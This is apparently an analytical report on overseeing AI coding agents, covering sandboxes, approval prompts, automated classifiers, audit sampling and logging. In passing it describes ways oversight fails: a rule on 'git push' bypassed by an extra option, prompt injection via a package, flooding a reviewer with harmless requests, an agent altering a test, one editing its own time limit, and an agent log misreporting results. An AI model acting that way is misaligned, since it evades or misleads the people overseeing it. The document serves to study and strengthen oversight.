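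Under the policy that OpenAI calls "on-request", the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval before going beyond it. Under "never", it doesn't stop for approval, so the choice of sandbox matters a great deal. If the sandbox is tight, the agent's commands stay within fixed limits, even though no person decides on any step. If the sandbox is switched off, a combination OpenAI calls "full access", neither the sandbox nor the approval policy would stop any step.

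Under "on-request", the script at step 41 needs the network, so the agent has to ask for approval. The request goes to the developer unless she has chosen an automated reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this option changes only who answers, not the sandbox or the approval policy. The reviewer is a separate agent that weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI separates the two roles because it optimises the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

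The two products therefore flag different steps. Deleting an old file inside the project folder stays within Codex's sandbox, so under "on-request" the command would ordinarily go ahead. Claude Code's auto mode, by default, blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Codex's boundary is simpler to state and enforce, but it doesn't protect files inside the project. That is reasonable if the developer has a backup, but without one a deletion could destroy a week of unsaved work.

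Deployers can also use the layers to make finer distinctions. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires a sandbox and turns on automated review. It allows network connections to expected destinations but requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### From judging steps to writing rules

A developer who approves actions manually decides whether a script may run when it comes up, but if she uses an automated step check, she has to decide beforehand what it should treat as dangerous in her company. Anthropic has her write this in ordinary prose, as if describing the company's systems to a new engineer, and name the code repositories, storage and internal services that the company trusts and the places that hold sensitive data. Until she does, the check treats only the project folder and the repositories already linked to it as trusted.

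A deployer can also add hard blocks and soft blocks. Nothing in the classifier can override a hard block, but a written exception or a specific request can override a soft one. For example, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" (overwrite the branch's shared history) authorises exactly that, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push.

Anthropic advises developers to start with the defaults, add the most important company services, and fill in the rest as blocks come up. This resembles the spiral that Baum and colleagues describe, except that a developer gets a notice when the classifier wrongly blocks a step but not when it allows a harmful one. If she revises her rules only in response to blocks, she will tend to loosen them, so she also has to read traces of the steps the classifier allowed.

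Claude Code can draft the description of trusted systems for her from the project's files and the commands in recent sessions. She accepts or discards the whole draft, and can edit it after accepting it. If she accepts it without much thought, one AI system has in effect written the policy that another enforces.

Where she puts an instruction also matters. If she types "don't push until I've reviewed this" during a session, the classifier treats it as a block. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, and it can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. This is most likely in long runs, when she is also least likely to be watching. A permission rule that denies the command isn't lost this way. However, such rules match the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that a rule covering "git push" misses the same operation written with an extra option in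 the middle.

The company also has to decide who may write the rules. A developer can add an exception that overrides her organisation's soft blocks, so a company that wants a firm limit needs a centrally managed rule that denies the action. The classifier ignores any of its settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own exceptions. Sakana's testers met this danger when their system tried to edit its own time limit.

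Even the final approval of the billing fix depends on such choices. By default, the agent may open a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into the main code, but it may not merge one that no human has approved. However, it may also push code directly to the main branch, an action that Anthropic's earlier engineering account listed as blocked. If the company wants a person to approve every change, it has to protect that branch in the repository or add a rule that sends the agent's pushes to a person for approval. Otherwise the developer may wrongly believe that no change can reach the main code without human approval.

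### Which steps need a checkpoint?

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives the most explicit criteria in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026). It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints, for instance for purchases above a certain amount.

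Whether an action can be reversed depends on its consequences as well as the action itself. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. A database change is hard to reverse if it triggers a sale or a contract.

IMDA treats scope of access as part of an earlier risk assessment. An agent poses less risk if it can read a database but not write to it, or if it has a few defined tools rather than control of a whole computer. Access to sensitive data or outside systems adds to the risk. IMDA advises deployers to narrow the agent's access before they add checkpoints, and to prefer fixed limits to instructions, for example by removing a tool rather than telling the agent not to use it.

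Novelty matters in two ways. An action can be unusual for this agent, or it can be of a kind that no approval policy covers yet. IMDA suggests refusing by default when no policy covers the action or when the human supervisor can't be reached.

Under these criteria, the billing fix would probably need two approvals instead of 60. Reading files and editing a private copy of the code need no approval, because reading changes nothing and she can undo the edits. Step 41 needs a checkpoint or a block because it writes to live customer records, and the release needs a checkpoint because it affects every future invoice. The altered test at step 44 meets none of the criteria except perhaps atypical behaviour, so the release checkpoint is useful only if she looks at the tests then.

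Reviewing only the irreversible steps could save many hours on longer jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API and found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a 27-hour job of about 1,600 steps would include about 13 irreversible ones. At five minutes each, the developer could review them in little more than an hour, whereas approving every step would take thirteen and a half hours. But someone or something has to identify the 13 in advance, and a reversible step can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it.

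Dayos, a business-automation company based in Singapore, used such criteria to sort requests to its internal IT agent into tiers, according to a company case in IMDA's framework. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
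| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes and the employee who asked confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | The agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | People do the work and the agent doesn't touch it |

The engineers focus on the 40% of requests where their attention is most likely to matter. But the top row shows how hard reversibility is to judge. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible. It can withdraw access, but by then someone may already have read a salary file, and a wrong grant might stand until an audit happens to sample it. The case also gives no error rates for the tiers, so it doesn't show whether Dayos drew the line in the right place.

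Deployers can move the line later by relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, an approach called *graduated autonomy*. Dayos plans to reconsider some of the work it now withholds from the agent as its safeguards improve and prove effective in use.

How long a track record an agent needs before deployers remove approvals depends on the stakes. If an agent handles 300 similar requests without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That may be good enough for password resets but is far too high for changes to a payment system. The record also becomes less reliable as evidence when the model, the tools or the type of work changes. Making auto mode the product default departs from this approach because it turns off most approvals in a new user's first session. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own tests and other people's sessions,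 which may involve different systems from the new user's.

### What users choose

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, conducted while manual approval was still Claude Code's default, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

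Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action (the gate in the previous section) and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary (the switch). That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users oversee the agent as closely as beginners do. Someone who approves every step can reject one when asked, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she stops approving steps, interrupting is one of the few ways left to correct the agent, so she would probably do it more often even if she paid less attention overall.

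Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually willing to delegate from the start. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone.

Claude Code also returns some decisions to the user on its own initiative. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval made up 11%. These stops can let a person make a decision that no rule anticipated, although the study couldn't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

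The company's August figures on users' settings suggest that many people had removed much of the manual check before auto mode replaced it. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. It found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly equivalent, such as permission to run any Python program. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, close to half had given the agent almost free use of the shell; otherwise, about a quarter had.

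Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Rules that explicitly block an action still apply in that mode, but only if someone has written them.

When a user clicks "don't ask again", a decision about one step becomes a standing rule, perhaps without the user thinking of it that way. Developers choose how long such a rule lasts. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a shell command is permanent for the project or command. Approval for the potentially more dangerous action therefore lasts longer, although CodeBuddy can ask again if a command looks suspicious.

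Auto mode removes some of this freedom. It suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so those commands go to the classifier, and it restores the rules when the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules still apply. If the developer has allowed the project's test command and the agent adds an option that points the tests at the live database, the rule may let the command run without the classifier reviewing it. The developer can prevent this by sending every shell command to the classifier, which delays each one slightly.

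All of these usage figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and published the August figures to support a change to it. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software, where they can test the result and often undo it. Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

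The 0.8% figure has different weaknesses. It covers a wider range of customers, but Anthropic could examine only single tool calls, not whole runs. An AI model classified the calls, and privacy rules kept researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Some of the actions may have been tests, and some customers may have had human reviewers whom Anthropic couldn't see. Jobs with many steps also count for more in the sample.

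The February figures cover late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to opt out of approving steps. Auto mode is now the default, so a session without manual approvals may mean that the user chose to skip them or just never changed the setting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but they now have to remember to arrange that review.

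## How well do people check individual steps?

A checkpoint prevents harm only if the person refuses the harmful step. When Anthropic tested whether people would refuse, in 2026, most approved the harmful step. They did worse as they saw more prompts, but they did badly from the start, so tiredness is only part of the explanation.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, where they approved or refused permission prompts. Once per session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

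Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't change with the length of the session. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, a developer who has already approved 40 steps of the billing fix would stop a dangerous 41st step between 5% and 17% of the time.

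Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because even if everyone had stayed as alert as the testers who saw the command early, 83% would still have approved it.

An obvious response is to use both the person and the check. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table is derived from those figures.

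| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check let through, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder than average for people to spot, which weakens the usual argument that a second reviewer will make different mistakes from the first.

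So adding a person who clicks through every prompt brings little benefit. The calculation doesn't show how well she would do if she saw three prompts a day, each raised because the check gave an uncertain result. She might read them more carefully, or less carefully because she knows the check is running.

The experiment also covered only one kind of danger, a command that is alarming on its face. The harm in step 41 instead depends on the database being live, which the billing developer may know when the check lacks that information. The testers didn't have this advantage because the code wasn't theirs, and they had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so it isn't clear whether real users would do better or worse. Anthropic, which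 was testing its own product, doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

In a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode withstands prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material that it reads. A testing company commissioned by Anthropic made 720 such attempts against Anthropic's recent models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions include fetching some "model files" with a tool that actually steals data, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch this. A person would probably miss it too, since nothing in the text of the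 command gives it away. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison has the advantage that the users were doing their own work. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

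This is weaker evidence than the experiment. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Then about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, reversing the ranking. This happens whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

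Users also chose their mode, and those who had switched to auto mode by June may have had more experience or better backups. "Manual approval" is an imprecise measure of human review because many users had written rules that let some commands run without review.

If the grading model shares the check's tendency to infer consent where there was none, it will score harm as something the user asked for, and auto mode's figure will omit that harm.

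### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users click reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people check. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, and someone who never reads anything approves 100%. Real users refuse more often than either, presumably because they have other reasons to refuse. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% said they intervene because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

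Better evidence of carelessness comes from planting a known danger, as Anthropic did, or from asking people. In the survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. So a developer might read every line of the billing fix and still approve step 41 without close review.

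Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. The data are self-reported, come from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative, and don't show causation.

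Developers may also approve requests because they have a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. If a deployer using graduated autonomy relaxes the rules because people have approved the last 500 requests, the agent may be gaining freedom as a result of its reviewers' inattention.

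### Do people judge plans better than steps?

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic cites this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

They may well do so, but the two rates aren't comparable, because a plan covers a whole job while a permission request covers one step of it. If a developer has a 3% chance of refusing each request, independently of the others, she has an 84% chance of refusing at least one of 60 requests, and a 39% chance of refusing at least one of 16. Real refusals probably cluster in jobs that are going badly, which would lower these figures, but people may still object to as many jobs through step approval as through plan approval.

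Rejecting a plan is also a normal way of improving it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described planning as a negotiation. The developers question the agent's choices, add detail and sometimes write the most important code themselves before letting it start. A developer who rejects a plan may therefore think it is nearly right, whereas one who refuses a command usually doesn't want the agent to run it.

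There is still good reason to expect people to judge plans better than individual steps, because plans give them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that users get the most information from plans and previews of file edits, and the least from the single line of raw command text in most approval prompts. But the extra information helps only if people can spot the problems in it.

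*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) directly tested how well people check an agent's steps. In a simulation, 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, three of which had flawed plans. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither.

The clearest case was a request for two currency exchanges. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent turned each step into a single action, so it missed one of them. Unless someone edited the plan, the task failed every time. Yet in the two groups that couldn't edit it, 89% and 80% of participants said they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among people who could edit it, the success rate rose only to between 10% and 13%. Editing could also spoil a good plan. On a simple alarm-setting task with a correct original plan, success fell from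 95% to 75% when people could change the plan but not the actions.

Involving people in the steps worked somewhat better. In a task to arrange a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Having people review each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. From their results, He and colleagues conclude that involvement during execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning. The evidence is thin, because only the trip task, one of six, improved significantly, and most of the trips still came out wrong. Average success across all six tasks was 54% with no involvement and 56% with involvement in both planning and execution, which is not a reliable difference.

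The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, and a flawed plan for exchanging currency is not a dangerous command. Even so, the experiment does not suggest that people judge plans well. Participants trusted flawed plans that looked orderly, and a more capable model's mistakes may look even more convincing.

Plan approval could also help by reducing the number of bad steps people have to catch. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies with 48 people supervising agents on live websites. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people didn't become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need a decision.

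Checking at intermediate points may also be better than approving every step or waiting until the end. In another experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. This result concerns efficiency rather than safety, but it fits the billing example, where a question after the diagnosis would have exposed the mistaken rounding theory before the agent built a fix on it.

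### Better prompts, and fewer of them

Approval prompts often leave out what the user needs to know to make the decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and classes 31 as uninformative approval. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The prompt at step 41 has the same defect if it shows the developer the script's name but not the database it writes to.

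The fact a reviewer needs may also lie several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing is wrong with the tool, the recipient or the file name, so a person who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse it.

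They tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per version, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
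| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last gain, from arranging them better, could be due to chance. Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the shortest one. More detail can also mislead reviewers. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a display designed to help people find an agent's errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

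Even the volunteers with the simplest prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, and people who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers saw one unsafe request among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

The same caution applies to the most encouraging figure for step approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these. They had short, plain-language descriptions and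 only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions exceeded the user's request.

In one of Yan's other two groups, an AI model cut the number of prompts by letting eight harmless actions through and sending the other ten to the person, including all seven bad ones. An ideal filter would do the same, but people still blocked only 53.9% of the bad actions. Removing most of the harmless requests didn't make them stricter, although a day of 18 actions may be too short for approval fatigue to set in.

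In the last group, participants wrote a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then approved two-thirds of the bad actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The rule-writers' overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. Yan attributes this to a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Writing a rule may also have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Part of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

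*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and concludes that escalating too many requests to a person can reduce safety. It also warns of flooding attacks, which exploit the reviewer's limited capacity. For instance, an attacker could trigger many harmless requests to tire the reviewer before a harmful one arrives. The result is theoretical, but it fits the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment.

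### Where step approval is still worth having

Step approval can still be useful. IMDA and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) both recommend it for irreversible and unusual actions, and the paper also recommends it for ambiguous ones. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Whether it is worth having a person approve a step depends on how well she reviews it. Suppose a step has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage, for an expected loss of $1,000 before any checks, and five minutes of a developer's time costs $8. If she adds as little to the automated check as Anthropic's testers did, her review prevents about $6 of damage and isn't worth her time. If she catches half of the 11% that the check misses, it prevents $55. The argument for step approval at high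 stakes therefore depends on the reviewer being better than the average tester.

It helps that she knows the company's systems, will have to live with the consequences, and may see only a handful of such requests on a long job. Being overcautious can also help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping so readily would be a nuisance on a routine job, but it is sensible for a payment or a database migration. High stakes don't guarantee care, though. Developers of safety-critical systems in Wu and colleagues' survey reported approving without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

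Deployers can try to make reviewers more likely to catch errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose breaks, rotation between tasks, and batch review, in which the person judges a complete unit of work instead of its fragments. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did. If staff approved 17 of 20 planted errors, the company would know not to count their approval as a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance. Their proposals also draw mostly on research into other kinds of automation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a mode in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands the action back to the person, who can change its details or add context before it runs instead of only approving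 it.

A new deployment is the other good case for step approval. At first nobody knows what the agent will try, and the automated check has no information about which of the company's systems are sensitive. A developer who approves the first few runs by hand may notice that the agent tends to run tests against any database it can find, and write a rule about it. She learns this from harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the benefit doesn't depend on her catching most of the harmful ones. None of these experiments followed a deployment through its first weeks, so they don't test this argument. The argument also suggests ending manual approval once she stops learning from the requests, since by then she has probably stopped reading them.

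## What monitoring does system-level oversight need?

A developer who stops approving an agent's steps loses the chance to veto them. She also loses the approval requests, which showed her what the agent was doing even if she read them carelessly. She then depends on records of the run, on alerts that point her to parts of it, and on having the time and skill to understand both.

### What to record

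Suppose a customer complains on Thursday about a strange charge, and the developer wants to know whether Monday's billing fix had anything to do with it. A log entry reading "ran test script, success" would hardly help her. For step 41, the script that ran against the live database, she would need something like this:

| What to record | Entry for step 41 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Coding agent and model version, acting for the developer under its own account | Did the agent do this, or a colleague? |
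| Permissions in force | Shell commands allowed; no rule about the live database | Did the agent break a rule, or had nobody written one? |
| The step and its arguments | Full text of the script and the database's address | Whose records could it reach? |
| Result | 14 rows changed, according to the database | What needs repair? |
| Reason given | "Testing the fix on realistic data" | What was the agent apparently trying to do? |
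| Links | Run number, position 41, and the earlier step that found the address | How did the agent get there? |

Logs should also record the agent's permissions, which are easy to leave out because they look like settings rather than events. If someone tightened the rules on Tuesday, the current settings won't show what the agent could do on Monday. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company whose payroll agent is a case study in IMDA's framework, sets permissions separately for each payroll run. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and a tamper-proof log records each step, including blocked ones. An investigator can then compare any payment with the credential that authorized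 it. Blocked steps belong in the log because repeated attempts may be the clearest sign that an agent has misunderstood its job.

Monitoring should take each step's result from the system the step affected, not from the agent's account. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent, one of whom ordered a pizza with side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

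The agent's stated reasons deserve similar caution. Passi and Singh warn, as does IMDA, that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. It can still give an investigator a lead. If the agent wrote "testing on a copy" but the address belongs to the live database, the investigator can find the mismatch only if the log keeps the reason and the action separately.

IMDA advises deployers to prioritize high-risk activities, such as database updates and payments, and to make sure that nobody can delete the record of a failed run. Logging every argument and result also carries a risk, because the log can become a second copy of the customer database. Terminal 3's agent receives reference numbers instead of employees' names and salaries, which reduces this risk.

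### Joining steps into runs

A provider can record a million steps and still not know what any agent did if it can't group those steps into runs. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to do this for requests to its public API, the service through which customers' own agents use its models. Its February 2026 study therefore covered only single tool calls. This was enough to estimate how common a type of action is, but not to reconstruct how actions combine.

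A reviewer who sees each call in isolation can miss problems that show up only across several calls. In the billing run, the agent reads a configuration file, writes a test script and runs the script. Each call is routine, but together they may show that the agent found the address of the live database in the file and used access that nobody had meant to give it. A deletion seen in isolation also looks the same whether or not the agent restored the file a moment later. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades its model ordered ever took place, and it suspects that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

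Anthropic can link the steps in a Claude Code session because Claude Code is its own product. This allowed it to report that, between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Neither trend would be visible if the calls were not linked.

Deployers are better placed than providers to make these links. The company running the billing agent can give each run a number and attach it to every call, and IMDA points to existing tracing standards, such as OpenTelemetry, that can help. The link can still be lost if work continues outside the agent. For instance, the agent might write a script on Monday that a server runs on Friday. Unless the script passes on the run number, Friday's changes won't be linked to Monday's run.

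### Steering, watching and auditing

Passi and Singh divide the overseer's work into steering the agent before a run, monitoring it during the run and auditing it afterwards. They argue that all three require the overseer to know what the agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour and be able to intervene in time. They find that builders concentrate on intervention, since a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. But the ability to pause an agent is of little use if the overseer can't follow its work well enough to tell when to intervene.

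**Steering** relies mainly on knowledge and control. It includes configuration, which sets boundaries such as a spending limit, and guidance, which gives the agent context or part of a solution. An agent with too little guidance has to guess, but writing too much takes so long that delegating is no longer worthwhile. In a small trial at the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a sparse one, but cost more to run. Steering also sets a standard for later monitoring. For example, if the developer has written that invoice numbers must never change, software can alert her when one does.

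With **real-time monitoring**, people have limited time to spot a problem. Many products show a scrolling log of tool calls, which is easy to build but hard to use while the agent is working. Passi and Singh recommend showing the few cues that would reveal a serious failure early enough to act. For example, one of the laboratory's researchers looked at a plot of a walking fly's left and right legs. The two lines should alternate, and if they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. For billing, the cue might be a count of changed customer records, which should stay at zero until release. Such cues catch only some failures, and a plot can look right even when the labels behind it are wrong.

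The response to an alert also has to be fast enough. IMDA suggests leaving low-priority alerts for a scheduled review, pausing the agent after high-priority ones until a person has reviewed them, and shutting it down after a catastrophic malfunction. If the database script finishes in two seconds and the developer takes five minutes to answer an alert, only an automatic pause can prevent the damage.

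**Auditing** after the run removes the time pressure but leaves a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a case in which researchers asked a five-agent system which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read, to produce a one-line answer. Passi and Singh would prefer to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. A developer who clicked on the altered test in the billing fix would go straight to step 44.

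An overseer could have all of this and still be ineffective, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The paper's four conditions for effective oversight are causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers roughly what Passi and Singh call knowledge and observation, and causal power covers control and much of intervention. The other two conditions concern the overseer's own state and motives. She lacks self-control, in this sense, if the job is so dull that she can't keep her attention on it. Her intentions don't fit the role if she doesn't want to reduce the risk, perhaps because her bonus depends on shipping the fix by Friday.

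Passi and Singh partly address this by asking deployers to give overseers time, training and authority, but they don't treat attention or motive as separate conditions. Sterz and colleagues' list is more useful for choosing overseers, while Passi and Singh's list is more useful for deciding what to build.

Procedures can also affect motives in unexpected ways. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let doubtful outputs through. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests a written justification for approving as well as for rejecting, which at least avoids making rejection more work than approval.

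### Random samples and alerts

Nobody can read every trace, so an obvious approach is to audit a random sample. This works well for common problems. If 5% of runs have a fault, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one faulty run.

Random sampling works badly for rare harms. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the chance that a sample of *n* runs contains at least one harmful run is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 100 runs, that is 9.5%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs, or 500 hours of reading at ten minutes per run, and that sample would contain only about three harmful runs on average. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every harmful run she reads. If she recognises 40% of them, she needs about 7,500 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

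The alternative is to have software pick out suspicious runs. IMDA lists fixed thresholds, such as repeated attempts at unauthorised access, along with statistical detection of unusual behaviour and agents that monitor other agents. If a company has 100,000 runs a month, of which 100 are harmful, an alert that flags 80% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones would flag 80 harmful runs and 999 harmless ones. Checking them all would take 180 hours, about a third of the time needed for the random sample, and reviewers would see 80 harmful runs instead of three.

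More than nine in ten of those alerts are false, though, even with a false-alarm rate of only 1%. The company could raise the threshold, but then it would miss more harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until she has enough evidence to justify intervening. The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

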